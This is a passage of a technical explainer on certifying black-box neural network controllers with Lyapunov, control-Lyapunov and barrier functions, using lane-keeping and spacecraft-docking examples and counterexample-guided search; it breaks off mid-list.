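# Certifying black-box neural network controllers with control-Lyapunov functions, and why continuous driving control remains hard

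## Controllers, stability and the functions that prove it

A controller is a rule that turns the observed state of a machine into a command for that machine. Thermostats and lane-keeping assistants in cars are examples. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote the rule as a formula. Many engineers now train a neural network instead, because a network can work with machines and sensors for which nobody has a good formula. But a trained network can do well in thousands of tests and still give the wrong command in a state that no test covered.

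Control theorists can prove that a machine behaves well by finding a function of its state, something like its energy, and proving that it falls along every path the machine can take. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892. Such a function is called a certificate because proving its properties over a whole region guarantees good behaviour there, even in states nobody tried. A control-Lyapunov function is similar, but it concerns the machine and its available commands before anyone has fixed a controller. Both kinds of function are hardest to find for a black box, a controller or machine that people can run but whose inner structure the proof cannot use.

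### A car in its lane

A controller might have to keep a car in the middle of its lane. The car's state is the list of numbers that, together with later commands, determines its future motion. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) uses two numbers for a car at constant speed: its sideways position and its heading. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses four, adding the rate at which each of these changes. The command in both papers is the steering angle.

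The dynamics are the equations that say how the state changes under a given command. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) has a model of a vehicle that follows a circular path at constant speed v, with sideways error d and heading error θ. On a straight road the model reduces to

d' = v sin θ,  θ' = (v/L) u

where the prime means rate of change over time, u is the steering command and L the distance between the axles. A car that points to the left drifts to the left, and turning the wheels rotates the car. Steering has limits, so the model caps u at 0.84 in either direction.

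The controller reads d and θ and returns u. Substituting its output for u leaves no free choice in the equations, so the controller and dynamics form one system, called the closed loop. Each command changes the state that the controller reads next. This complicates verification of a neural network controller. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that any looseness in the bounds proved on the network's output feeds back into its input and grows with time.

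A single number is enough to show how the theory works. Let the state be x, the target x = 0, and the dynamics

x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

With u = 0, x grows at a rate proportional to its size, like a car sliding off the crown of a steeply cambered road, where the slope pulls harder the further the car slides. The command u can counteract this growth, but only with limited force.

### Settling and staying

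An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in once it gets there. It is asymptotically stable if paths that start near it stay near it and converge to it. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) place asymptotic stability between a weaker form, in which paths only stay near the equilibrium, and a stronger one, exponential stability, in which the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential.

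The example shows the difference between the grades. Under the controller u = −x, the closed loop is x' = 0 for every x between −1 and 1, so the car stays at whatever offset it started with. Under u = −2x, with u limited to the range from −1 to 1, the closed loop is x' = −x near the centre, and every path that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to zero.

That open interval is the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. At x = 1 the strongest pull toward the centre only balances the drift, and beyond that point x grows under any command. A forward invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside. The states between −0.8 and 0.8 form such a set under both controllers, but only the second brings the car back to the middle.

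### Lyapunov functions and the energy picture

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces Lyapunov's method using a pendulum with friction. The pendulum's angle over time has no convenient formula, but its total energy is easy to write down, and friction drains that energy at a rate proportional to the square of the pendulum's speed. We can therefore tell, without solving the equations of motion, that the pendulum must come to rest.

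A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. For a closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller, it satisfies three conditions on a region around the target:

1. V is zero at the target.
2. V is positive at every other state.
3. V falls along every path: at every state other than the target, V' = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest, so the third condition means the motion always has a downhill component. One can check this condition state by state, without simulation.

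Sublevel sets can be used to show that these conditions imply convergence. A sublevel set contains all states where V is below a chosen number c. Suppose it is bounded and lies wholly inside the region where the conditions hold. A path that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise to c, so the set is forward invariant. V keeps falling along the path but cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the path would stay forever in a closed shell of states that excludes the target. V's rate of fall has a positive minimum on that shell, so V would eventually drop below the limit, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the path converges to the target.

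The certified region of attraction includes only sublevel sets of V that fit inside the proved region. A state isn't necessarily safe just because V falls there, since a path from that state can later cross into a part of the state space where V rises, and never return.

The pendulum's energy does not quite qualify as a Lyapunov function, since at the top of each swing the speed is zero and for an instant the energy does not fall. LaSalle's theorem covers such cases, but one can also choose a better function. For a damped spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂, Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, uses V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which falls at the rate x₁² + x₂² and therefore falls everywhere except at the target. Sontag also cites the converse theorems of Massera and Kurzweil, which show that every globally asymptotically stable system has a smooth Lyapunov function, but not how to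 find it.

In the example, V = x² satisfies the first two conditions. Under u = −2x with the cut-off, V' equals −2x² for |x| ≤ 1/2 and 2|x|(|x| − 1) for larger |x|. V' is therefore negative for 0 < |x| < 1, and the sublevel set V < 1 is exactly the region of attraction.

Digital controllers act in steps, so for them the third condition becomes V(next state) − V(x) < 0. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly stronger condition, that V drops by at least κV(x) per step for some fixed κ > 0, which gives exponential convergence. If the example moves in 0.1-second steps, with next state x + 0.1(x + u), the command u = −2x takes x to 0.9x and V to 0.81V.

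In discrete time the state jumps, so a single step can take it outside the region where the proof holds. Yang and colleagues intersect a box of states with a sublevel set of V, and require both that V decrease and that the next state stay in the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for continuous time, which is that the motion point inward wherever the sublevel set meets a face of the box. Using the intersection can certify a considerably larger region than using only a sublevel set that fits inside the box. In a two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, each step shrinks the state by a tenth, so the whole square from −1 to 1 is forward invariant, yet the largest sublevel set that fits inside it is a disc with about 79 per cent of its area.

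### Control-Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is specific to one closed loop, so a different controller may need a different function. A control-Lyapunov function (CLF) is specific to the dynamics and the set of allowed commands. Like a Lyapunov function, a CLF V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, but its third condition is different. V'(x, u) denotes the rate of change of V in state x under command u.

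- V is a Lyapunov function for the controller π if, for every x other than the target, V'(x, π(x)) < 0.
- V is a CLF if, for every x other than the target, there is some allowed u with V'(x, u) < 0.

With V = x², the example gives V'(x, u) = 2x(x + u). The strongest command toward the centre gives the lowest value, 2|x|(|x| − 1), so V can be made to fall exactly when x lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not zero. The size of this region depends on the command limit. If u could only range from −0.5 to 0.5, the region would shrink to the nonzero states between −0.5 and 0.5. A different V would not enlarge the region, because beyond the limit |x| grows under every command. Requiring V to fall at a rate of at least κV also shrinks the region. The condition then holds only up to |x| = 2/(2 + κ), which for κ = 2 is half the original interval.

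In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) use a CLF to define, for each state, the set of commands that make V fall fast enough. Any controller that always picks from this set, and whose output does not change too abruptly with the state, stabilises the system. If any decrease in V is enough, the set at x = 0.4 contains the commands from −1 up to, but not including, −0.4. At x = 0.9, it narrows to the commands from −1 up to, but not including, −0.9.

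A CLF shows that a good controller can exist, but a particular controller may still fail. For example, V = x² remains a CLF when the controller is u = −x/2, but that controller gives x' = x/2 and the car leaves the road. To certify a trained network, one must also prove that its command lies in the permitted set in every state of the region.

The strictness of the inequality matters too. Dawson and colleagues state the basic CLF condition with "≤ 0" and present it as a certificate that some controller achieves asymptotic stability. In the example, the controller u = −x meets this weaker condition everywhere between −1 and 1, because V' = 0 there, but it never brings the car closer to the centre. Their condition for exponential stability adds a term cV with c > 0, which rules out such controllers.

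The theory behind CLFs goes back to the 1980s. Artstein (1983), in *Stabilization with relaxed controls*, proved that a smooth function of this kind exists exactly when a continuous feedback rule can stabilise the system, provided one allows relaxed controls, which are in effect mixtures of commands that a machine can approximate by switching very fast. The proviso falls away when the command enters the dynamics linearly, as it does in x + u. Artstein's proof did not produce the controller. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied a formula that does. For a single command, let a be the part of V' that does not involve u, and b the factor that multiplies u. Then

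u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b, and u = 0 where b = 0,

makes V fall at the rate √(a² + b⁴). In the example a = 2x² and b = 2x, so the formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x and the closed loop x' = −√5 x.

That derivation assumes unlimited commands, and here the formula exceeds the limit of 1 once |x| passes about 0.31. With a single command, cutting it off at the limit still makes V decrease wherever some allowed command does, because V' is linear in u and the limit lies between that allowed value and the formula's value. With several commands, cutting each one off separately can stop V from decreasing. *Universal formulas for feedback stabilization with respect to Minkowski balls* (2000) gives explicit formulas for certain sets of limited commands.

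Some systems have no smooth CLF, even though they can be steered to any state. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can roll forward and backward and turn but cannot slide sideways. If the target is directly beside the cart, the cart must first turn one way or the other, and no rule that varies continuously with the state can make that choice in every state. The usual neural network controller, whose output is continuous, therefore cannot park the cart at a given point and angle from every starting state. Lane keeping at constant speed avoids this problem because the car does not have to come to rest.

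### Barrier functions

Often the car only has to stay between the lane markings, and its position within the lane does not matter. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* treats the car as a rectangle that must not cross the lane boundaries. This requirement is a form of forward invariance, which a barrier function can certify. The sign of a barrier function h separates safe states from unsafe ones, and no trajectory can cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. Ames and colleagues take h ≥ 0 as safe (other authors reverse the sign) and trace the idea to Nagumo. In the 1940s he showed that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the safe set is invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 on the boundary.

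Modern versions also apply a condition inside the safe set, requiring h' ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may then approach the boundary but must slow down as it gets near. If some allowed command satisfies this condition in every state, h is a control barrier function, the counterpart of a CLF.

Suppose the car in the example must stay within |x| ≤ 0.8. Take h = 0.64 − x² and α(h) = h. At the edge, x = 0.8, the command must be −0.8 or lower. At x = 0.4, any command up to 0.2 is acceptable, including some that let the car drift outward, whereas the CLF V = x² requires a command below −0.4. For this reason, Ames and colleagues argue against using a Lyapunov function when safety is the only goal, because it also makes every smaller sublevel set invariant, which rules out harmless movement.

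### Why tests of a network leave gaps

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and, except in the last layer, passes every result through a bent function such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on the states in the training data, but it doesn't fix the output between those states. For example, two ReLU units are enough to reproduce the controller u = −2x with its cut-offs, and three more can add a spike between x = 0.601 and x = 0.609 that raises the command from −1 to +1 at its tip. If we test every hundredth from −0.99 to 0.99, V falls at all 198 states other than zero. Yet a car that starts at 0.7 moves inward only to about 0.608 and stays there. A single simulated run from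 0.7 would expose this defect, because on a line every path inward from that side must pass through it. In the four-dimensional lane-keeping model, paths can go around a defect of the same width, and a grid with 200 values per axis has 1.6 billion points but still leaves gaps between them.

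## Choosing what to prove and what must be known

An engineer who wants a certificate has to decide what it should prove and whether the controller may still change. The engineer also has to find out how much can be known about the network and the machine, because some proofs need every weight in the network and every equation describing the machine, while others need only the ability to run the system.

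### Convergence, safety or both

Convergence suits tasks such as lane keeping, where the system should return to a resting state after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function proves convergence, but as Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) point out in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, it shows only that some region of attraction exists, not how large it is. An engineer who needs convergence from a particular set of starting states must therefore check that a certified sublevel set contains all of them.

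It is hard to make a neural network controller converge to an exact point. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, often bring the machine near the target but not exactly to it, according to *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. Even when the machine does converge, V falls ever more slowly near the target, and a tiny decrease is hard for a verifier to distinguish from none. For this reason, the proofs in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leave out a small ball around the target. Under some further conditions, they establish practical stability, which means that the machine ends up close to the target but may never converge to it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers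 the inside of the ball with a separate calculation and uses an automated solver only outside it.

A safety claim needs no resting state, and a barrier function allows the machine more freedom of movement than a Lyapunov function does. But a safety claim may guarantee less than it appears to, as Kim (2026) shows in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*. Engineers often use the distance to an obstacle as their barrier function h. Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so at ten metres from the wall no command can prevent the crash, even though h is still positive. Kim calls such an h a candidate until someone proves that, in every state of the claimed safe set, some allowed command satisfies the barrier condition. For the wall, that proof works only if the set excludes every state in which the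 distance is less than v²/(2b), where v is the speed toward the wall and b is the strongest braking.

Kim also warns about machines that are safe when they do nothing. Many demonstrations use a robot model in which the command sets the velocity directly. A command of zero then stops the robot at once, so it cannot hit a stationary obstacle, and the barrier function adds little. The car on the cambered road, by contrast, slides out of its lane when u = 0. But a controller can still satisfy any safety claim about stationary obstacles by keeping the car parked.

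If the machine has a job to do, the claim should therefore include reaching a goal. One can pair a Lyapunov function with a barrier function, or use a single reach-while-avoid certificate, whose goal is a region instead of a point. For a controller π that acts in steps, such a certificate is a function V with numbers α > β and ε > 0 for which:

1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
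3. In every state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step under π lowers V by at least ε.

A path begins with V at or below β, and V keeps falling until the path reaches the goal, so the path never reaches an unsafe state. If ψ is the lowest value of V, then V can fall at most (β − ψ)/ε times, which limits how long the path can take to reach the goal.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the car can start anywhere with |x| ≤ 0.7, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1, and |x| ≥ 0.9 is unsafe. With steps of 0.1 seconds and the controller u = −2x with its cut-offs, V = x² meets the conditions for β = 0.49, α = 0.81 and ε = 0.0019. The bound is then about 258 steps, although a car that starts at 0.7 needs only 21. The bound is this loose because it is calculated as if V fell at every step by only its smallest decrease, which occurs just outside the goal.

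The three conditions do not constrain what the machine does after it reaches the goal. That is acceptable for docking, where the task ends on arrival, but a car that has returned to the middle of its lane has to stay there. Edwards and colleagues give another certificate for this case, which also proves that the machine stays in a chosen set after it arrives.

### A spacecraft that must dock

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies reach-while-avoid certificates to a small spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is the spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane, which takes four numbers. The controller commands two thrusts, each of which can take any value from −1 to +1 newton, so its actions are continuous. The goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres around the other craft.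 The spacecraft must not stray too far or break a speed limit, which is 0.2 metres per second at the target and rises slightly with distance.

They first simulated networks of several sizes on 4,000 random trips each. All but the smallest docked easily. Obeying the speed limit was harder, and larger networks were not reliably better at it. A network with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the limit on only 5 per cent of trips. Networks with 64 neurons per layer kept to it on 100 per cent of trips, and those with 200 on 92 per cent.

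For the proofs, they chose a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate network with two hidden layers of 30. They wanted the smallest networks for which the search would finish in a reasonable time. An extended version of the paper lists their other changes to the original benchmark. They cut the starting distance from 150 metres to 5 and the layers from 256 neurons to 20, and replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU. They also changed the reward to measure distance along the two axes instead of in a straight line, because the resulting behaviour was easier to verify.

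Mandal and colleagues made five runs for each of five starting squares, which extended from 1 to 5 metres on either side of the target. A run succeeded if, within 12 hours, it produced a controller and a certificate that passed Marabou, a neural network verifier. With plain reach-while-avoid certificates, one of the 25 runs succeeded, on the smallest square, after three hours. More runs succeeded when they fixed the value of V in the goal and unsafe states in advance, which left the network less to learn. All ten runs on the two smallest squares then succeeded, with a mean time of 1.9 hours on the 2-metre square. Two of five succeeded on the 3-metre square, and none on the larger two.

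Chaining controllers together extended the proof to a larger area. The first controller docks the spacecraft from a small square. The second only has to bring it into states from which the first provably docks, and each later controller relies on the one before it in the same way. Five controllers covered a square extending 11 metres on either side. This took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of the five runs at each stage, and three of the five runs at the first stage failed. The proof applies to a program that switches between the five networks, not to a single network that can dock from 11 metres.

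The proof guarantees arrival, but its bound on the number of steps is loose. The study sets β to 1 and ε to one ten-millionth. If V never falls below −10, the value it has in the goal, the bound allows about 110 million steps. In simulation, networks with 16 or more neurons per layer docked in 50 to 59 steps on average. An operator with limited fuel would need a much tighter bound.

### A fixed network, or one trained with its certificate

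Mandal and colleagues first trained their controllers with reinforcement learning, then adjusted the controllers' weights together with the certificates' until the proof succeeded. This co-training changes the controller, so it is not an option for someone who must certify a network exactly as it is, for example because a supplier delivered it or because it has already passed expensive road tests.

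A CLF alone gives no guarantee about such a network. The same holds for safety, since a theorem in *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) derives from a control barrier certificate only that some safe controller exists. Mandal and colleagues use "control Lyapunov function" as another name for a Lyapunov function, so a reader has to check whether the decrease condition is stated for the network's own command or only for some allowed command.

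A CLF can be connected to a fixed network in two ways. The first is to put the network's command into V' and prove that the result is negative throughout the region, which makes V a Lyapunov function for that closed loop. If the check fails, the network may still be stable, because another V might pass. The second is to replace any command outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside it during operation. In the one-dimensional example, suppose V = x² must fall at a rate of at least V/2. At x = 0.4 the unstable controller u = −x/2 gives −0.2, and the correction changes this to −0.5. The guarantee then applies to the network combined with the correction, since the network alone is still unstable.

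Checking a fixed network is usually harder than training one together with its certificate. Long, Cortés and Atanasov try both in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. One of their fixed controllers has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum must first swing back and forth. It is hard to find a function V that falls at every step of such motion, so they instead required a weighted average of V over the next 15 steps to lie below its present value. This condition held in all 10,000 states they sampled, and a 20-step version held in all 1,000,000 sampled states for a pole on a cart. They did not prove either condition over a whole region, and they describe formal verification of such networks as still too demanding for existing tools.

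Training the controller and certificate together did produce formal proofs for a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a drone with six state variables. The proofs extended at most three steps ahead, but using three steps instead of one increased the pendulum's certified area from 42.87 to 89.59.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It also studied docking, but with linear formulas instead of neural networks. One version of the search kept certified designs as starting points for further changes, and every run produced new certified designs. The other version searched for good controllers first and certificates afterwards, and only 2 of its 9,399 controllers turned out to have a certificate of the required form. The certificates had to establish a speed limit and a docking time as well as stability, so the other 9,397 controllers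 were not necessarily unstable. Still, the result suggests that good performance in simulation is a poor guide to whether a controller can be certified. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same problem for neural networks under random disturbances, where engineers retrain the controller and try again to certify it without any indication of what to change.

The best-known successes concern controllers trained jointly with their certificates. They include *Neural Lyapunov Control* by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), the work of Dai and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2023), and the larger certified regions of Yang and colleagues (2024). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark whose controller and certificate were also trained jointly. People have certified fixed controllers too, and the framework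 of Edwards and colleagues accepts a closed loop that is already complete. But the certified region or running time in a joint-training paper is weak evidence of what can be proved for a fixed network.

### Two meanings of "black box"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for people to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The difference matters for proofs. Mandal and colleagues call their networks black boxes in the first sense, but Marabou reads every weight. The verifier described by Li and colleagues likewise needs the dynamics, controller and Lyapunov function as readable programs so that it can propagate bounds on the state through each operation. Neither tool requires a person to understand what the weights mean. If the network is secret, one can only supply a state and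 record the command it returns.

The dynamics can also be known or unknown, which gives four cases. The Lipschitz constant in the table is an upper limit on how fast a function's value can change with its input.

| Weights | Dynamics | Strongest guarantee available | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Proof of convergence, safety or reach-while-avoid over a whole region | The equations match the machine |
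| Known | Unknown | The same kinds of proof, through a model fitted to data or directly from samples | A proved limit on the model's error, or a known Lipschitz constant or other known structure of the dynamics |
| Unknown | Known | Proof for every command the network could give, or from samples of its commands; full proof if a correction may change the commands | Dynamics that tolerate the worst command, or a known Lipschitz constant of the network; for a correction, a valid CLF or barrier function |
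| Unknown | Unknown | Proof from samples of the closed loop; without a known constant or structure, only a statistical guarantee | A known Lipschitz constant or structure of the closed loop, or suitably random samples |

When everything is known, the proof can be as strong as the mathematics allows. *Hyperlyve* (2026), for example, proves asymptotic stability for the exact nonlinear equations. But "known" only means that someone has written down equations and is willing to rely on them. Mandal and colleagues use a linear approximation of orbital motion. In the VNN-COMP benchmark, a small neural network trained to imitate a drone replaces the drone's equations, so the proof applies to that network and not to the drone itself.

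Fitting a model to data makes this problem explicit. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* first identifies a model and then verifies a co-trained controller on it. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) caution that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system is hard to quantify, especially for nonlinear systems. They focus on methods that work directly from recorded data, without a model. Some of these methods give deterministic guarantees, but only by assuming a Lipschitz constant or other structure.

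If the dynamics are known and the weights are not, the simplest sound approach is to assume that the network could output its extreme values in every state, as some methods Everett mentions do. This certifies nothing for the car in the example, because a command of +1 pushes the car to the right from anywhere in its lane. The approach can work for a machine that stays safe under any command.

A Lipschitz constant helps because it limits how much the network's output can change between queried states. The spike that the tests missed in the one-dimensional example has a slope of at least 500, so a guaranteed limit below 500 would rule it out. But the constant has to be a true upper limit. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) estimates it for a black-box system by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a safety factor. On the grid that missed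 the spike, the steepest slope is 2, so the safety factor would have to be at least 250, which is larger than any reasonable choice.

When engineers can inspect neither the network nor the machine and have no such constant, the guarantees are much weaker. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) covers systems with random disturbances and gives only probabilistic guarantees about a single step, because stronger ones are generally unattainable. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) covers methods that search simulations for failures and estimate how likely they are. Such a search can prove that a controller is unsafe in the simulator by finding a failure, but it does not prove the controller safe if it finds none.

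## How the learner searches for a candidate

No general recipe produces a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system. Most methods therefore guess a function, check it, and use the errors to improve the guess. A learner proposes a candidate, and a verifier either proves the candidate's conditions over the whole region or returns a counterexample, a state that breaks one of them. Computer scientists call this alternation counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

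1. Draw a finite set of sample states from the region.
2. Fit a candidate V, together with a controller if the controller may still change, so that the conditions hold in every sample state.
3. Give the candidate to the verifier.
4. If the verifier proves the conditions over the whole region, stop, because V is a certificate.
5. If it returns a counterexample, add that state to the samples and go back to step 2.

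Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, ran this loop on the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, inside a circle of radius 100 around the target. Their V was a network with two hidden neurons, and it passed in the third round, after two counterexamples. A learner can easily fit one new point and then fail right beside it, so they also added random states near each counterexample. How many to add is a matter of judgement, and Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, count this among the weaknesses of the whole approach.

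Abate and colleagues could not guarantee that the loop would stop, and its running time did not consistently rise or fall with the size of the network. At radius 500, the loop timed out for a network with two hidden neurons, took 12 seconds for one with 50 neurons in a single layer, and took 372 seconds for one with 200. It also timed out for all five networks with two hidden layers. To guarantee that the loop stops, the learner has to choose its candidates more carefully.

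### Asking a demonstrator

*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses the loop to find a CLF. The candidate V is a polynomial with fixed terms, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and the learner searches for their weights.

The CLF condition complicates this search because V only has to fall under some allowed command in each state, and which command works depends on the unknown weights. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore use a demonstrator, a controller that already seems to work. The learner sends it a state and receives a command, without examining how the demonstrator computes it. For a given state and command, V' is a weighted sum of known numbers, so requiring V to fall there gives a linear inequality in the weights.

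The verifier checks, without using the demonstrator, whether some allowed command decreases V in every state. If it finds a state where none does, the learner queries the demonstrator there and adds another inequality that V must satisfy. A bad demonstrator cannot produce a false certificate, but the search fails if its answers rule out every valid V. The proof covers V and a controller computed from V, for example with Sontag's formula. A black-box network could act as the demonstrator, but the procedure would not certify the network itself.

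### Why a counterexample removes many candidates at once

The damped spring from the first section shows what one inequality does. Its dynamics are x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − x₂. Suppose the learner considers only functions of the form V = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + x₂², so that each candidate is a point (a, b) in a plane. Then

V' = −bx₁² + (2a − b − 2)x₁x₂ + (b − 2)x₂².

- The learner tries a = 1, b = 0, which is twice the spring's energy. At the state (1, 0) this V does not fall. V' equals −b there, so a valid candidate needs b > 0, and half the plane drops out.
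- The learner tries a = 3, b = 1. At the state (1, 1) V' equals 2a − b − 4, which is 1 for this candidate. Every candidate with 2a − b ≥ 4 drops out.
- The learner tries a = 1, b = 1. Now V' = −V, and the verifier accepts.

A cut never removes a valid candidate, because a valid V has to decrease at every state, including the counterexample. It removes a substantial share of the remaining set when the rejected candidate is near the centre, but may remove very little when the candidate is near the edge. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) describes the learner of Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan as essentially proposing the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits into the remaining set. Chen and colleagues' own learner proposes the analytic centre, roughly the point with the largest product of distances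 to all the cuts.

Chen and colleagues apply this cutting-plane method to a fixed, trained ReLU network. They assume piecewise affine dynamics, meaning the next state is a linear formula plus a constant, with a different formula in each region. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, and so is the closed loop. The candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix, and for a given state the change in V over one step is linear in the entries of P.

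The loop provably ends if the set of valid matrices contains a ball of some radius r. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to n³/r², where n is the number of state variables. Each cut shrinks the set of remaining candidates but never removes any of the ball, so the learner must propose a valid matrix before the remaining set becomes too small to contain the ball. The guarantee does not apply if the set of valid matrices is too thin to contain any ball, or is empty. If it is empty, the cuts may eventually remove every candidate, which proves that no V of this form exists, but they may also continue forever.

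Chen and colleagues quickly certified a small, fixed network controlling a system with two state variables. The network had three layers of ten neurons and imitated a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. They first searched the original controller's region of attraction, scaled down to 89 per cent, and found a valid P after 10 rounds and 9.8 seconds. With a richer V that also depends on the next state, they could search the full-size region. This search took only 5 rounds but 51 seconds, and it certified a larger area.

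### The Lyapunov risk

A quadratic V has ellipses as its sublevel sets, and the true region of attraction may have a very different shape. A neural network can match that shape more closely, but V' is then no longer linear in the weights. A counterexample therefore no longer makes a flat cut through the space of weights, and the proof that the search terminates no longer holds.

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang and colleagues train a network V and a controller together by gradient descent. The quantity they minimise is the Lyapunov risk, computed on N sample states:

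L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

- max(0, −V(xᵢ)) penalises samples where V is negative.
- max(0, V'(xᵢ)) penalises samples where V rises along the path of the closed loop.
- V(0)² penalises a value other than zero at the target.

Every Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but so do some functions that are not Lyapunov functions. If V is zero everywhere, for example, all three terms vanish. The verifier would reject this V, but gradient descent cannot lower its risk any further. Abate and colleagues add a margin, so that training penalises any sample where V is below a small ε or V' is above −ε. This rules out the zero function. However, a continuous V that is zero at the target must fall below ε near it, so some penalty always remains.

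The formula adds the terms with equal weight, but their relative sizes depend on the scale of V and the unit of time. Doubling V doubles the first two terms and quadruples V(0)². Measuring time in milliseconds instead of seconds divides V' by a thousand and leaves the other terms unchanged. Averaging also reduces the contribution of any single state. With 500 samples, one state where V rises at a rate of 0.05 adds 0.0001 to the risk, the same amount as V(0) = 0.01. Subtracting 0.01 from V would correct the value at the target, but correcting the rise may require a different shape of V.

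Chang and colleagues add another term when they want a larger region of attraction. They report that this term, which has an adjustable weight, can have a major effect on the controller. Such weights can vary widely between experiments. Chaudhury and colleagues train controllers without a Lyapunov function, using computed limits on where the machine can go. They gave a term that rewards tight limits a weight of 0.5 in one experiment, 4 in another and 40 in a third.

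For a pendulum, Chang and colleagues obtained a V that satisfies the conditions in every state within a distance of 6 from the target, except in a small ball around it. Learning took about 235 times as long for a two-link robot with four state variables as for the pendulum with two. They also had to relax the conditions slightly for the robot and for a fan-driven aircraft with six state variables, to avoid numerical problems in the verifier. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) raise the more serious objection that the method does not ensure that the controller, at the target, outputs the command that holds the machine there. If it doesn't, the target is not an equilibrium, and the proof of convergence fails.

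### Networks that are positive by construction

If the form of V makes it zero at the target and positive elsewhere, two of the three terms in the risk disappear. The oldest way to ensure this is to write V as a sum of squares of polynomials. Control engineers often require −V' to be a sum of squares as well, which turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This needs no neural network, but the program grows quickly with the number of variables and is sensitive to rounding errors. In Chang and colleagues' examples, only the pendulum's sum-of-squares function passed a complete check. The method also fails for some very simple stable systems because they have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

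Networks can use squares too. Abate and colleagues square the values in the last hidden layer and add them with positive weights, which makes the positivity term negligible for most of the training. Lyapunov-Net takes any network h and sets V(x) = |h(x) − h(0)| + γ‖x‖² with a small γ > 0. This takes almost no extra computation, but it only guarantees the easy conditions, that V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and doesn't make V decrease.

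*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a positive V can still halt training. Its example is V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which is positive everywhere except at zero but has a local minimum near x = 0.90. Suppose the learner uses this V while it trains a controller for the car on the cambered road. Training rewards commands that reduce V, so a car that starts near this minimum moves to it. There the command −0.90 cancels the drift and the car stops. V' is zero at that state, so max(0, V') is also zero, and the risk does not reveal the problem.

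The remedy is a V whose gradient vanishes only at the target. There are several ways to build one, and each restricts V differently:

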